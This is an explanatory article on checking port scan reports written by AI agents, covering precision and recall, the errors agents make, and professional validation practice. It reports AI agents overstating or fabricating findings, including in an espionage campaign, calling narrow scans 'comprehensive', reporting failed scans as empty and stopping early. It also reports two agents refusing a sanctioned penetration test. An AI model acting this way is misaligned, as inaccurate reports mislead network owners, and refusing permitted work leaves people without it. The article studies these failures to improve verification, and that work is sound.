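# Spot-checking port scan results produced by AI: what a few verified results show about the whole scan

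## What does an AI-run port scan report, and when is the report right?

In a port scan, a program called a port scanner sends short messages to many computers on a network and works out from the replies which of them run services that accept connections, such as web servers or databases. Administrators scan their own networks to find services they should close or protect from outsiders, and attackers scan other people's networks to find a way in. Either can now use an AI agent, a language model that runs tools such as a port scanner, reads their output and writes a report.

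The report usually lists hosts (computers or other devices with a network address) and the open ports on each. A quick way to decide whether to rely on it is a spot check, which means retesting a few entries and judging the whole list by them. How much a spot check can show depends on what an entry means and on what the person who asked for the scan counts as a successful scan.

### Addresses, ports and replies

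An Internet Protocol (IP) address identifies a device on a network. One device can run many services, so a connection also needs a port number to reach the right one. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which carries most popular internet services, uses 16-bit port numbers, which allow 65,536 values. Web servers conventionally use ports 80 and 443. A port is open when a program on the device accepts connections at that number. The smallest unit a scan can test is an address-port pair, which is one port on one address. A typical entry in a scan report, called a finding, is one such pair labeled "open".

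Before two programs exchange data over TCP, their computers complete a three-way handshake. *RFC 9293* (Eddy), the current TCP standard, illustrates it with sample numbers. Computer A sends a SYN ("synchronize") message with sequence number 100 to a port on computer B. B replies with a SYN/ACK, which carries its own sequence number, 300, and acknowledges A's message by naming 101 as the next number B expects. A then acknowledges B's number, and the connection is established. If no program on B is listening on that port, then under the standard, B should reply with a reset (RST) instead.

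Nmap, a free scanner that dates from 1997, relies on this rule. By default it sends a SYN packet as if to open a connection, waits for the reply and breaks off before completing the handshake. *Port Scanning Techniques*, a chapter of Nmap's manual, explains which label each reply leads to. Some replies are error messages in ICMP, the protocol network devices use to report that they could not deliver a packet.

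| Probe | Reply | Label |
|---|---|---|
| TCP SYN | SYN/ACK | open |
| TCP SYN | RST | closed |
| TCP SYN | ICMP "unreachable" error | filtered |
| TCP SYN | none, after several attempts | filtered |
| UDP packet | UDP packet | open |
| UDP packet | ICMP "port unreachable" error | closed |
| UDP packet | other ICMP "unreachable" error | filtered |
| UDP packet | none, after several attempts | open or filtered |

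A SYN/ACK is evidence that a port is open, and an RST is evidence that it is closed. If there is no reply, a firewall may have dropped the probe, or the probe may have been lost on a busy network. Because probes can get lost, Nmap sends the probe several times before it prints "filtered". "Filtered" means that Nmap could not determine whether the port is open, so reading it as "closed" treats missing information as a negative result.

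A missing reply is even more ambiguous for the User Datagram Protocol (UDP), which carries domain-name lookups and other traffic. UDP has no handshake, and for most ports Nmap's UDP probe is an empty packet that a program may not answer. Nmap prints "open|filtered" when it gets no reply, because it can't tell whether the port is open and the program ignored the probe or a firewall dropped it. Version detection, an extra scan that tries to identify the service on a port, can help to distinguish the two cases. Closed UDP ports also slow the scan, because many systems limit how often they send the ICMP error. At one message per second, the limit the Nmap manual gives for one version of Linux, scanning all the UDP ports on a host takes more than 18 hours. Some auditors skip UDP, which the manual calls a mistake.

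Each of these labels describes how the port appears to the scanner, which can depend on where the scanner is. Nmap's *Port Scanning Basics* gives the example of port 135, which can appear open to a scanner on the same network and filtered to one across the internet, at the same time and with the same options. A re-test from a different place can therefore disagree with a finding that was correct from where the agent scanned.

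ZMap and Masscan are two other scanners suited to very large ranges. ZMap, released by researchers in 2013, made it much easier to scan all of the roughly four billion addresses in IPv4, the older and still common address format. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) reports that Masscan, which takes a similar approach, finds notably fewer hosts. It also warns that a TCP reply establishes only a potential service, because devices between the scanner and the target often send replies that look like they come from a service.

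### An AI-run scan, step by step

An agent that runs a scan reads the scope, chooses a command, runs it, reads the output and writes a summary. *Kali & LLM* (2026), a tutorial from the makers of Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, gives a small example. The user asked Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model, in plain English, for a port scan of scanme.nmap.org, a host that the Nmap project provides for practice. The model chose the command `nmap -sV scanme.nmap.org`, where `-sV` turns on version detection. It sent the command to a Kali machine through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for language models to call outside programs. The command took 14 seconds, according to the log. The model then read the output and presented the results to the user.

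The choice of command determines how many ports a scan tests. The user had not said which ports to scan and the command listed none, so Nmap would have used its documented default of 1,000 TCP ports per host. That is about 1.5 percent of the possible TCP ports, and no UDP ports. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2026) includes a log of a much broader scan. The agent had to survey a block of 256 addresses, minus a few exclusions, through one particular network interface, and it ran Nmap with the option `-p-`, which covers ports 1 to 65,535. "I scanned the target for open ports" would be a true summary of either run, although the second tested about 65 times as many ports per host.

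Larger systems go through the cycle many times. The system in *When Do Decision Models Help LLM-Driven Network Discovery?* (2026) looks for live hosts within a set address range, then for open ports on those hosts, then for the services and operating systems behind the ports. The language model proposes an Nmap command. A separate decision model estimates the probability that the command is valid, and when its confidence is low, another language model judges the command. Software then runs the approved command under a time limit, extracts the results and stores them in a knowledge base, from which it builds the next prompt. The port scan covers only hosts found alive in the first phase, so if a host doesn't respond in that phase, the report omits all its open ports. The time limit guards against commands that hang, but a scan that stops early may also leave part of its range untested.

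### Four meanings of "it worked"

Someone who says a scan worked may mean only that it ran. Even that can fail without an obvious error. In the Kali Linux tutorial, the tool server first started without Nmap. Its log gave the server's status as healthy, and the warnings just below listed Nmap among the missing programs. The tutorial caught the problem and installed Nmap, but someone who read only the status line would have believed that the agent had a scanner.

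"It worked" may also mean that the scan covered its scope, probing every address-port pair the person asked for and no excluded address. A command can run without error and still not cover the scope. For example, Nmap scans only 1,000 ports by default, so a default scan is incomplete if the person asked for all ports.

The person may instead mean that the reported ports are actually open. A false finding is a reported port that is not open, whether the mistake happened during the scan or when the agent wrote the report.

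In the strictest sense, a report is right only if it includes every open port within the scope. An open port it leaves out is a missed finding. A scan with full coverage can still miss ports, because probes and replies get lost. Durumeric and colleagues cite a measurement in which an internet-wide scan with one probe per target missed about 2.7 percent of web hosts. That scan involved no AI, and an agent that copied its output perfectly would miss the same hosts.

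Published evaluations of AI agents do not always separate these meanings. *From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025) tested six systems on penetration tests, which are authorized attacks that begin with scanning and go on to exploit what it finds. The tests used deliberately vulnerable practice machines and measured the share of subtasks each system completed. In the reconnaissance phase, which included Nmap scans and other ways of gathering information, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, PentestGPT and PenHeal completed 100 percent of the subtasks, AutoAttacker completed 75 percent and Gemini 2.0 Flash 63 percent. These models are now well behind the frontier, but the choice of measure matters more here than their age. Huang and colleagues preferred completion rates because precision and recall do not naturally capture partial progress through an attack. That is reasonable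 for an attack, where one good entry point may be enough, but a network owner who wants an inventory most needs to know how many ports were falsely reported or missed, and even a 100 percent completion rate does not show that.

### Precision and recall

Every address-port pair in the scope falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the port is open and whether the report lists it. Precision and recall are calculated from the counts in these groups.

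| | Port is open | Port is not open |
|---|---|---|
| **In the report** | real finding (*a*) | false finding (*b*) |
| **Not in the report** | missed finding (*c*) | correct omission (*d*) |

Precision is the share of reported findings that are real, *a* / (*a* + *b*). Recall is the share of real open ports in the scope that the report contains, *a* / (*a* + *c*). A checker can measure precision by testing each entry in the report, which covers the upper row of the table. Recall also requires *c*, the number of open ports the report omits, and finding *c* exactly requires the ground truth, the full set of ports that are in fact open. The person who built a laboratory network has this information, but there is often no such record for a live network, and Durumeric and colleagues describe the lack of ground truth as a standing difficulty of internet scanning.

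A hypothetical example shows how much the two measures can differ. A company asks an AI agent to test 1,000 TCP ports on each of 4,096 addresses, arranged in 16 blocks of 256, for a total of 4,096,000 address-port pairs. The agent reports 1,200 open ports on 300 hosts. A checker retests 30 of the 1,200 findings and finds all 30 ports open.

The 30 confirmed findings are 2.5 percent of the list. They are evidence about precision, and they limit how many of the other 1,170 findings are likely to be false. How much they limit it depends on how the checker picked the 30. They are not evidence about recall, because all 30 came from the upper row of the table, the ports the agent reported as open. If all 1,200 findings are real, recall is 100 percent if the network has exactly 1,200 open ports within the scope, but only 50 percent if it has 2,400. The checker would have confirmed 30 out of 30 in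 either case.

A missing block would be just as invisible. Suppose the command for one of the 16 blocks failed and the agent continued without it. The 1,200 findings would then come from 15 blocks, an average of 80 per block. If the sixteenth block resembles the others, the report is missing about 80 open ports, and recall is at most 1,200 out of 1,280, or about 94 percent. The missing ports might also be especially important, for example if that block held the company's databases.

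Scoring the report by the share of all pairs it classifies correctly would not help either, because open ports are so rare. Even if the network has 2,400 of them, a report that listed none would classify about 99.94 percent of the 4,096,000 pairs correctly. Re-testing all 1,200 findings would establish the report's exact precision, but still not its recall.

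## How can the AI's report differ from what the scan found?

An AI-run scan produces the scanner's output and a report that the agent writes from it. Scanner and network errors, such as lost probes, affect both. The agent can add its own errors when it chooses the commands, judges whether they worked, reads the output, lists the results or decides when to stop.

The table illustrates six such errors using the company from the previous section, which asked for a scan of 1,000 TCP ports on each of 4,096 addresses in 16 blocks.

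| The agent's error | Example | Effect on the report |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower scan than asked | It tests only the 100 most common ports | Missed findings |
| Failure taken for an empty result | A firewall blocks the scanner from one block, and the report gives that block no open ports | Missed findings |
| Truncated output | The output is too long for the model, and the last 50 hosts drop out | Missed findings |
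| Misread reply | It lists ports that Nmap labeled "filtered" as open | False findings |
| Invented entry | It adds port 443 to a web server on which Nmap found only port 80 | False finding |
| Stopping early | It writes its final report after 10 of the 16 blocks | Missed findings |

Four of the six leave out real open ports, and retesting the ports on the list cannot reveal those.

### Scanning less than the task asked for

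An agent may narrow a scan to save time and may not mention this in its summary. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested several agents on a university network, including their own system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising language model assigns tasks to other agents. Part of a log they published shows how hard a narrowed scan can be to notice. To find live hosts, ARTEMIS pinged the addresses in each block of 256, then tried 15 common TCP ports on those that did not answer. A host whose firewall dropped the ping and all 15 probes would have looked like an unused address, even if it had other ports open.

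In its log, the agent nevertheless described its work as "comprehensive port scanning" of the department's critical infrastructure. Lin and colleagues do not call this wrong, and the agent did examine some hosts more closely, since the log also lists a service on port 8081, which was not among the 15 ports. But the word "comprehensive" doesn't show which addresses and ports the agent tested.

A scan can also be too narrow because the agent runs it from only one place. *Incalmo* (2025) describes a system in which a language model plans attacks on networks of several hosts. It reports that the system did not seem to understand that scans from different network locations can give different results. In the company's case, an agent with this weakness might scan the database block from outside a firewall, get no replies, and never repeat the scan from a machine inside.

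### Failures reported as "nothing found"

A scan that failed and a scan of a network with no open ports can lead to the same report. Strike's *Don't ask the model if the agent did its job*, an article by a company that runs AI attack tests for clients, lists five possible reasons for the phrase "no findings":

- The target was offline.
- A firewall blocked the scanner.
- The login details did not work.
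- The agent's software environment lacked a program that the agent tried to run.
- The agent tested the target properly and found nothing.

Only the last of these is a result about the target's security. In Strike's own tests, the agent's environment had no working browser program in 66 of 180 runs. An earlier automatic check had caught only 14 of the 66, because it looked for command-line error messages and the agents started the browser in another way. These are a vendor's own figures and concern browsers, but the same problem occurred with Nmap in the Kali Linux tutorial.

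Lin and colleagues' study contains three more cases. Claude Code (Anthropic's programming agent) and MAPTA (a system for testing web applications) refused the task, and Incalmo stalled early in reconnaissance. All three ended with zero findings on a network where other testers found dozens of vulnerabilities.

An agent can introduce an error when it turns port scan output into a count. If Nmap is missing, the output is an error message. An agent that only looks for lines marked "open" would count zero, just as it would for a block where every port is closed. The report might then state that the block has no open ports, and a reader would assume the ports had been scanned.

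### Output that the model did not read as a whole

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The output of a large scan may not fit, so software has to shorten or split it.

*When Do Decision Models Help LLM-Driven Network Discovery?* simulates a case in which prompts become too long for the model. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, is given a window of 4,096 tokens, which are short pieces of text. Some of the simulated hosts are decoys that advertise 780 open ports each. On a network of 100 hosts, a single decoy increased the length of later prompts from 2,248 tokens to 4,812, so the software had to cut them. The simulation assumes that the model then proposes useful commands only a quarter as often. The larger model in the study had a window of at least 128,000 tokens and never reached its limit, so this problem depends heavily on the model and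 the size of the network.

Splitting the text can cause other errors. *Structured Extraction of Vulnerabilities in OpenVAS and Tenable WAS Reports Using LLMs* (2025) tested how well GPT-4, GPT-4.1, Llama-3, Llama-4 and DeepSeek could turn reports from two vulnerability scanners into structured records. The models received the text in blocks of about 9,000 characters, and a cut inside a technical section could lead to truncated or invented content.

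Port scans can have the same problem. Nmap prints a host's address once, above the list of its ports. If a cut separates the address from part of the list, the model could assign those ports to the wrong host. Each misplaced port would be a missed finding on the right host. It would also be a false finding on the wrong host, unless that port is open there too.

A better model does not necessarily solve this. In one of Strike's tests, against a bank, a model read the agent's log in pieces and concluded that an anti-bot check had blocked the login. A later piece of the log showed that the login had succeeded. Strike gave the file to two models, one costing 20 times as much as the other, and neither connected the two passages.

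### Misread replies

An agent can also read the whole output and misinterpret it. For example, Nmap might label 40 UDP ports on a server "open|filtered", meaning it could not determine whether each port was open or filtered, and the agent might list all 40 as open.

ARTEMIS made this kind of mistake with web logins. It tried default passwords on a login page, received the reply "200 OK" and reported that it had logged in. "200 OK" means that a web request succeeded, but here the site had only returned a page. The logins had failed, and the site had redirected ARTEMIS back to the login page. Lin and colleagues point out that a person who can see the page in a browser would easily notice this. ARTEMIS had copied the reply correctly, so a checker who only compared the report with the log would have found the same "200 OK" in the log.

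Some targets send misleading replies on purpose. *ATOBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how agents verify vulnerabilities when a target returns false evidence, instructs its agents to treat every reply as untrusted. They can't base a finding only on a statement by the target, and they must keep suspected findings separate from verified ones. A port list could make the same separation by putting "open|filtered" ports in their own column.

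### Invented entries

A language model can write a convincing scan result when no scan has taken place. In *Chatbots in a Honeypot World* (2023), researchers told ChatGPT to act as a Linux terminal and typed Nmap commands into it. No scanner ran, but ChatGPT replied with what looked like Nmap reports, including a version number, a start time and a count of closed ports.

The researchers wanted invented output because they were exploring honeypots, decoy systems that imitate real computers to deceive attackers. *ReconPotBench* (2026) scores language models on how authentic and consistent such output is, and open ports are one of its eight categories.

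The ChatGPT output from 2023 contains mistakes that reveal it was made up. It reported 990 closed ports for a command that tests only the ten most common ports. For two scans of the same machine, both with Nmap's default range of 1,000 ports, it reported 997 closed ports and then 994. A newer model may well avoid such mistakes, so consistent numbers are weak evidence that a scan took place.

Anthropic has described false claims by an AI agent that had working tools and a real task. In September 2025, the company detected a spying campaign by a group it considers Chinese and state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code to target roughly 30 organizations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, including mapping internal networks across several address ranges and cataloging hundreds of services.

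According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The attackers therefore had to validate all its claims carefully. Anthropic gives no error rate, and none of its examples involves an open port. The account is good evidence that an agent can make false claims during a real operation, but it doesn't show how many, if any, of the hundreds of cataloged services were reported falsely.

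In *APT-Agent*, Li, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) measured how often an AI agent invented commands, though not how often it misreported scan results. They built the agent on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and had it attack Metasploitable 2, a deliberately vulnerable practice machine. The agent used modules from Metasploit, a library of attack tools, and had to call them by their exact names. Of 53 calls, 16 (30 percent) named modules that do not exist. In one example, the agent called `exploit/linux/ssh/openssh_user_enum`, but the real module was `auxiliary/scanner/ssh/ssh_enumusers`. Li and colleagues then added software that compares each name with a list of 3,253 real modules and substitutes a close match, which repaired 10 of the 16 calls.

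The 30 percent figure does not carry over to port lists, because an agent has to recall a module's name from memory but can copy an open port from the output in front of it. Li and colleagues found that reconnaissance consistently detected the services and their versions on their practice machine. This is encouraging, but the result comes from a single machine, which is so widely used that a model may know its services from its training data. Invented ports are harder to notice than invented modules, because a call to a module that doesn't exist fails when it runs, whereas a false line in a finished report causes no error.

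### Stopping early

An agent that decides for itself when to stop may stop too soon. In Lin and colleagues' study, the human testers had up to ten hours and submitted findings throughout. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, marked its work complete in under 20 minutes, and CyAgent, a research system, did so in just under two hours. To counter this, ARTEMIS summarizes the progress, clears its supervising model's context and starts a new session when that model ends the work with time remaining. *Incalmo* reports that in some trials the model captured one critical asset and stopped, although it could have queried another part of the system for further attack paths.

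An agent can also leave a host too soon. Eight of the ten human testers found that a remote-control device called TinyPilot gave them control of a Windows machine. ARTEMIS reported minor configuration errors on the device and moved on. It found the serious vulnerability only when Lin and colleagues gave it hints, which suggests that ARTEMIS could exploit the vulnerability but did not look long enough or in the right place.

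A time limit can have the same effect as a decision to stop. The simulation in *When Do Decision Models Help LLM-Driven Network Discovery?* gave each run ten minutes and measured the share of open ports that the run found. The "frontier" model represents a large commercial model whose speed and accuracy the researchers assumed rather than measured. The figures below are for agents without the extra decision model.

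| Model and method | 10 hosts | 100 hosts | 1,000 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, one host per command | 100% | 52.2% | 5.4% |
| Frontier model, many hosts per command | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one host per command | 75.5% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, many hosts per command | 100% | 100% | 91.6% |

Scanning one host at a time was the main cause of the losses. Even when an idealized planner replaced the language model, this method found only 508 of the 1,295 open ports (39 percent) on the largest network. Every run found all the live hosts, so a report from the frontier model's worst run could have listed every live host correctly and still left out about 95 percent of the open ports.

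### Valid and false findings on a live network

Lin and colleagues' study is also the most useful source on how often an agent's claims are false, although it counted vulnerabilities, not open ports. The study used the network of a university's computer science department, which had about 8,000 hosts in 12 subnets, five of them reachable only through a private connection. Ten security professionals took part.

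ARTEMIS ran in two configurations. One used GPT-5 throughout, and the other rotated among five supervising models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Claude Sonnet 4 doing the individual tasks. Both ran for 16 hours, but Lin and colleagues scored only the first ten to match the time the humans had. They checked the submissions with the university's IT staff.

| Tester | Submissions | Valid | Valid share |
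|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 82% |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| Ten professionals combined | 71 | 69 | 97% |

Eight of the ten professionals had a valid share of 100 percent. The other two had 83 and 75 percent because each had one submission rejected.

The valid share differs slightly from precision because Lin and colleagues also rejected duplicates, which are real findings that a tester reported twice. Of the five rejected submissions from the GPT-5 configuration, four were invalid and one was a duplicate. Both rejected submissions from the better configuration were invalid. The professionals had one invalid submission and one duplicate.

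ARTEMIS has a separate module that tests whether each finding is relevant, tries to reproduce it, and sends it back if it can't. Six false findings still passed this check in the two runs combined, so an agent's statement that it has verified a result is not enough to rely on.

Two false findings in 11 is 18 percent, but with so few submissions, chance could have moved that figure a long way. If every submission had the same independent chance of being false, the exact 95 percent interval for that chance would run from about 2 to 52 percent. At the low end, two or more false findings in 11 would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and at the high end, two or fewer would be just as rare. For the GPT-5 configuration, with four false findings in 11, the interval runs from about 11 to 69 percent. The intervals overlap so much that the study can't show which configuration makes fewer false claims.

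Each configuration also ran only once. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for evaluating such agents, warns that a single run is rarely representative because small early variations can lead to very different outcomes. It recommends repeating runs and scoring them both separately and together, since a later run may find what an earlier one missed.

The study also gives an idea of how much a mostly correct report can leave out. The better ARTEMIS run had 9 valid findings, while the ten professionals together had 49 different ones. Comparing one run with ten people understates ARTEMIS's skill, since individual professionals had between 3 and 13 valid findings and only one of them had a higher total score. But the owner of the network needs to know how many vulnerabilities exist. There were at least 50, because ARTEMIS also broke into an old server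 that the professionals had given up on when their browsers refused to load its login page. The 9 findings were therefore at most 18 percent of the total. Retesting all 11 submissions would have shown the owner that 9 were real, but it would not have revealed the 41 or more that were missing.

The models in the study date from 2025, and their successors are much more capable, so the rates may well be out of date. A limited search found no newer trial on a live network that reports what share of AI and human testers' findings were valid. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) gives newer evidence on the kinds of error. It describes a review by five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, of 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026. In these studies, agents repeatedly took plausible output as proof that an action had worked.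 They also relied on outdated information, filed information under the wrong host or account, and passed their errors on to other tools and agents. The reviewers advise against letting the same model carry out an action and decide whether it succeeded.

The review also shows how much results can depend on the test. Incalmo, which found nothing on Lin and colleagues' university network, reached its targets in 37 of 40 environments in one laboratory evaluation the review cites. The best competing system reached them in 3.

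### Error rates for port lists

None of these figures is an error rate for a list of open ports. The limited search found no study that gave AI agents a network with known open ports and counted the false and missing entries in their reports. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, states that agents can accurately identify open ports, but the figure it gives, 95.86 percent, is for a system that identifies which protocol a service uses, not whether a port is open.

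*When Do Decision Models Help LLM-Driven Network Discovery?* provides the closest measurement, which is port recall in a simulation. The simulation assumes that every host answers honestly, and port recall does not count false entries, so the result shows how an agent can run out of time but not how often one misreads or invents a port.

False findings may be rarer in port lists than in penetration tests, because copying "443/tcp open" from Nmap's output is easier than judging whether a login succeeded, and software can do the copying without a language model. Missed findings could be just as common, because a narrow command, a failed scan or an early stop leaves out ports just as it leaves out vulnerabilities. There are no published error rates for AI-written port lists, so the recipient has to estimate them from the list itself.

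## How do security teams check AI scan results today?

Security teams rarely know the true state of a live network, so they often judge an AI agent's report by retesting some of its entries. What they learn depends on which entries they pick. A limited search found no survey that counted how practitioners pick them, but published advice and testers' accounts describe several habits.

### Choosing which findings to retest

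Many teams start with the most severe findings. Bright Defense's *Confidence in Automated Pen Testing Drops to 9%* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells penetration tests, advises confirming critical findings before spending time fixing them. NHIMG, a site that offers security courses, also recommends prioritizing by risk and notes that no universal standard exists for how deeply to check each type of finding.

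In a port list, the severe entries might be databases or remote-login services that outsiders can reach. Mistakes about these do the most harm, so it makes sense to check them first. But if the company's report of 1,200 open ports contains 40 such entries and the checker retests only those, the other 1,160 remain untested. The 40 may also be more reliable than the rest, for example because the agent ran version detection only on them.

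Another habit is to retest whatever looks surprising, such as a database port on a printer. This is a good way to find errors, because invented, misread and misplaced entries often conflict with what an administrator knows about the network, but it is a poor way to estimate how common errors are. Suppose 60 of the 1,200 findings are false, and 40 of those 60 are among 100 entries that look odd. Retesting 30 of the odd entries would turn up about 12 false ones, while retesting 30 random entries from the whole list would turn up one or two. A checker who applied the error rate among the odd entries to the whole report would estimate 40 percent instead of the correct 5 percent.

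The easiest choice is to retest the first few entries on the list. This can quickly reveal errors present from the start, such as the agent scanning the wrong network or making up the whole list. But the company's report lists an average of four open ports per host. If the agent sorted the list by address, the first 30 entries would cover only seven or eight hosts, probably all in the first of the 16 blocks. Retesting them would not reveal a mistake that began later, such as ports assigned to the wrong host after the software split a long output.

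Some testers also skip manual checks that would only repeat what the scanner found. A tester writing for Acunetix, which makes a web application scanner, told a project manager that he saw no need to validate a certificate flaw or an outdated operating system by hand, because he would get the same information any other way. Skipping these checks saves time when the report comes straight from a scanner, but if a language model wrote the report, someone still has to check that the scanner produced that information.

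The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes a diary by security practitioners, takes the stricter view that testers need to verify every finding because every tool gives false positives. This can take days for vulnerabilities, but it is much more practical for open ports, because a short program can try to connect to all 1,200 reported ports and a person then needs to check only those that don't respond as expected.

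### What professional guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* in 2008, long before AI agents could run scanners, but much of it still applies. The guide describes port scanning as highly automated, though it notes that interpreting the results is not. For example, a scanner may find port 80 open and report a web server there only because web servers usually use that port. NIST says that confirming this takes additional steps, such as version detection. Even version detection can mislead, because an administrator can change the identifying information the service returns.

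A checker can therefore confirm one part of a finding without confirming the rest. If the agent reports "port 80 open, Apache web server", a successful connection confirms that the port is open, but the program listening on it may not be Apache.

NIST also describes using several vulnerability scanners as common practice, since testers can compare the results and may find vulnerabilities that one scanner missed. The SANS Internet Storm Center cautions that a second tool may also be wrong, especially if it tests in the same way as the first. Two port scanners can also produce different results without either being wrong. NIST notes that results differ by scanner, and that some scanners work better through a firewall while others suit scans from inside it.

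NIST describes a stronger way to verify a reported vulnerability, which is to exploit it. If the attack succeeds, the vulnerability is real. But exploitation can damage the system, and NIST considers it the riskiest part of an assessment. Verifying an open port is much less risky because it requires only a connection.

The payment card industry has a more formal procedure. Its security standard requires companies that handle card payments to have an Approved Scanning Vendor scan their internet-facing systems for vulnerabilities at least once every three months. According to the text that WithPCI reproduces, an assessor then checks the past 12 months of reports, including any repeat scans, to confirm that the company resolved its vulnerabilities and met the requirements for a passing scan.

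*Disputes*, a help page from the scanning vendor Tenable, explains how a company can dispute a finding it considers wrong. To pass, the company must resolve every vulnerability that scores 4.0 or higher on a standard severity scale from 0 to 10. If it believes one is a false positive, it submits a justification, which a certified security engineer accepts or rejects. Tenable's assessors must ensure that each dispute has appropriate evidence.

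The procedure also covers scans that did not finish. Tenable's *Dispute Reasons* lists scans that could not finish because of interference, such as a device blocking the scanner. The company must then provide evidence that the failure poses no risk to its card data. HelpSystems' *Disputes* describes a similar rule for inconclusive findings. An AI agent that reports a blocked scan as "no open ports" skips the step of providing evidence.

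Disputes correct false findings much better than they correct missed vulnerabilities. A company has a strong reason to contest a false finding that makes it fail, but it can't dispute a vulnerability that is absent from the report, and it has little reason to look for one. The industry's rules address scan quality partly by checking the vendors. *ASV Qualification Requirements v3.0* (2017), from PCI SSC, the council that sets the rules, tightened the requirements for vendors' internal quality assurance and clarified how a vendor can appeal after failing a laboratory scan test. If the council knows exactly what is on the laboratory network, such a test can reveal missed vulnerabilities, but only on that network.

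Guidance for AI systems calls for more information about errors. OWASP, a nonprofit organization for software security, released an early version (0.1.0) of its *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* in 2026. The standard requires testing platforms to disclose their false positive rate, their false negative rate and which vulnerabilities they cover. It also requires evidence for findings and a process for human review, but it only recommends reproducing findings independently.

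These disclosures would give a report's reader a starting point that a spot check alone can't. But for now, buyers have to take much of this on trust. Astra, a security testing company, warns that the standard has no certification body or mandatory outside audit, so vendors could claim to meet it without proof.

### What practitioners say about AI findings

In June 2026, Pentest-Tools.com, which sells security testing tools, surveyed 158 practitioners who used AI-assisted tools to assess or validate vulnerabilities. *AI pentesting in 2026* (2026) reports that 74.1 percent of them used AI for scanning and discovery, but only 34.8 percent used it to retest vulnerabilities and validate fixes.

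Of the 158, 147 had used AI to generate findings, and 87.8 percent of these had encountered findings that needed significant manual validation. Of the 147, 61.2 percent said this happened "sometimes" (5 to 25 percent of findings), and 26.5 percent said "frequently" (more than a quarter of findings).

These figures are estimates from the respondents' experience. They don't measure error rates, because a finding that needs a lot of checking may turn out to be real. The respondents were also describing vulnerabilities, which usually take more judgment to confirm than open ports.

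In its survey, Pentest-Tools.com asked whether respondents' teams could sort and validate more than 500 possible vulnerabilities from a single test. Of all respondents, 20.3 percent said they already had a workflow for this, 38.6 percent said the volume would strain the team, and 29.7 percent called it unmanageable. Among teams that ran fewer than five tests a month, 4 percent had a formal workflow. The company treats its comparisons by testing frequency as a rough trend because some groups were small.

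One respondent described a tool that produced 300 findings. Sorting them took two days, and 250 were "junk", which included invented vulnerabilities but also duplicates and weaknesses that an attacker could not exploit. Someone checking a port list should likewise separate ports that are wrongly reported as open from open ports that are listed twice or pose no danger.

When asked about their biggest frustration, respondents also named false positives, fabricated findings and invented exploits most often, in 51 of 156 responses. ITPro's *I bought the tool to save time* quotes a security manager who complained of "confidence that turns out to be just a big lie." According to Pentest-Tools.com, a team that catches one fabricated finding examines later findings more closely.

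The company also concludes that practitioners use AI most where mistakes are easiest to catch. That is plausible for false findings in a port list, since a retest takes seconds, but much less so for missed ports, which a reader may never notice. A list of frustrations probably understates missed findings too, because people don't report misses they haven't noticed.

Another survey, by Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, covers missed findings. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) draws on five years of the company's test data and a survey of 455 security leaders and practitioners. It became known mainly for two figures, 9 percent and 78 percent, which publications describe differently. Muncaster (2026) reported the results for a trade magazine in *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%*.

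| Source | What fell from 29 to 9 percent | What 78 percent reported |
|---|---|---|
| Cobalt's summary | "Full automation as a preferred approach" (gives only the 20-point drop) | False negatives from automated tools |
| Muncaster, headline | Trust in automated AI vulnerability scanning | Not mentioned |
| Muncaster, article | Organizations relying entirely on AI automation for testing | Fully automated scanning tools missed critical vulnerabilities |
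| Bright Defense | Support for relying entirely on automation | Critical false negatives from fully automated scanning tools |

Preferring full automation is different from trusting it or using it. A person may trust a scanner to find common problems and still want a human to test the rest. Cobalt's summary does not quote the survey questions, but its wording suggests that the 9 percent figure measures a preference. Bright Defense makes the same point and adds that the figure does not mean that 91 percent reject AI tools. It reports that 47 percent preferred a mix of automation and human testing, and 44 percent favored automation for low-risk environments. The three figures add up to 100 percent, so respondents may have chosen one of three options, all of which included some automation.

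The 78 percent figure counts everyone who had experienced a miss, whether once in a career or every week. Cobalt's summary refers to "automated tools", which could include conventional scanners without a language model. Some of the remaining 22 percent may have had misses that nobody discovered, because a team learns of a missed vulnerability only if something else reveals it, such as a human tester or an attack.

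Both companies benefit from the concerns they report. Pentest-Tools.com sells scanners that can verify some of their own findings. Cobalt sells an automated penetration test that its human testers direct, which matches the mixed approach many of its respondents preferred. This doesn't make the answers false, but both surveys record what people remember and prefer, not how often a tool was wrong.

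### Using a second agent to check the first

If a team has too many findings to check by hand, it might ask another language model whether each one is real. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a researcher at XBOW, which builds AI agents for penetration testing, warned against this in a 2025 security conference talk, *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*. Dolan-Gavitt reported that simply asking a model produced very high false positive rates, and that letting an agent run commands did not solve the problem. One agent appeared to have read a password file on its target, but a quoting mistake in its command had made it read the file on its own machine.

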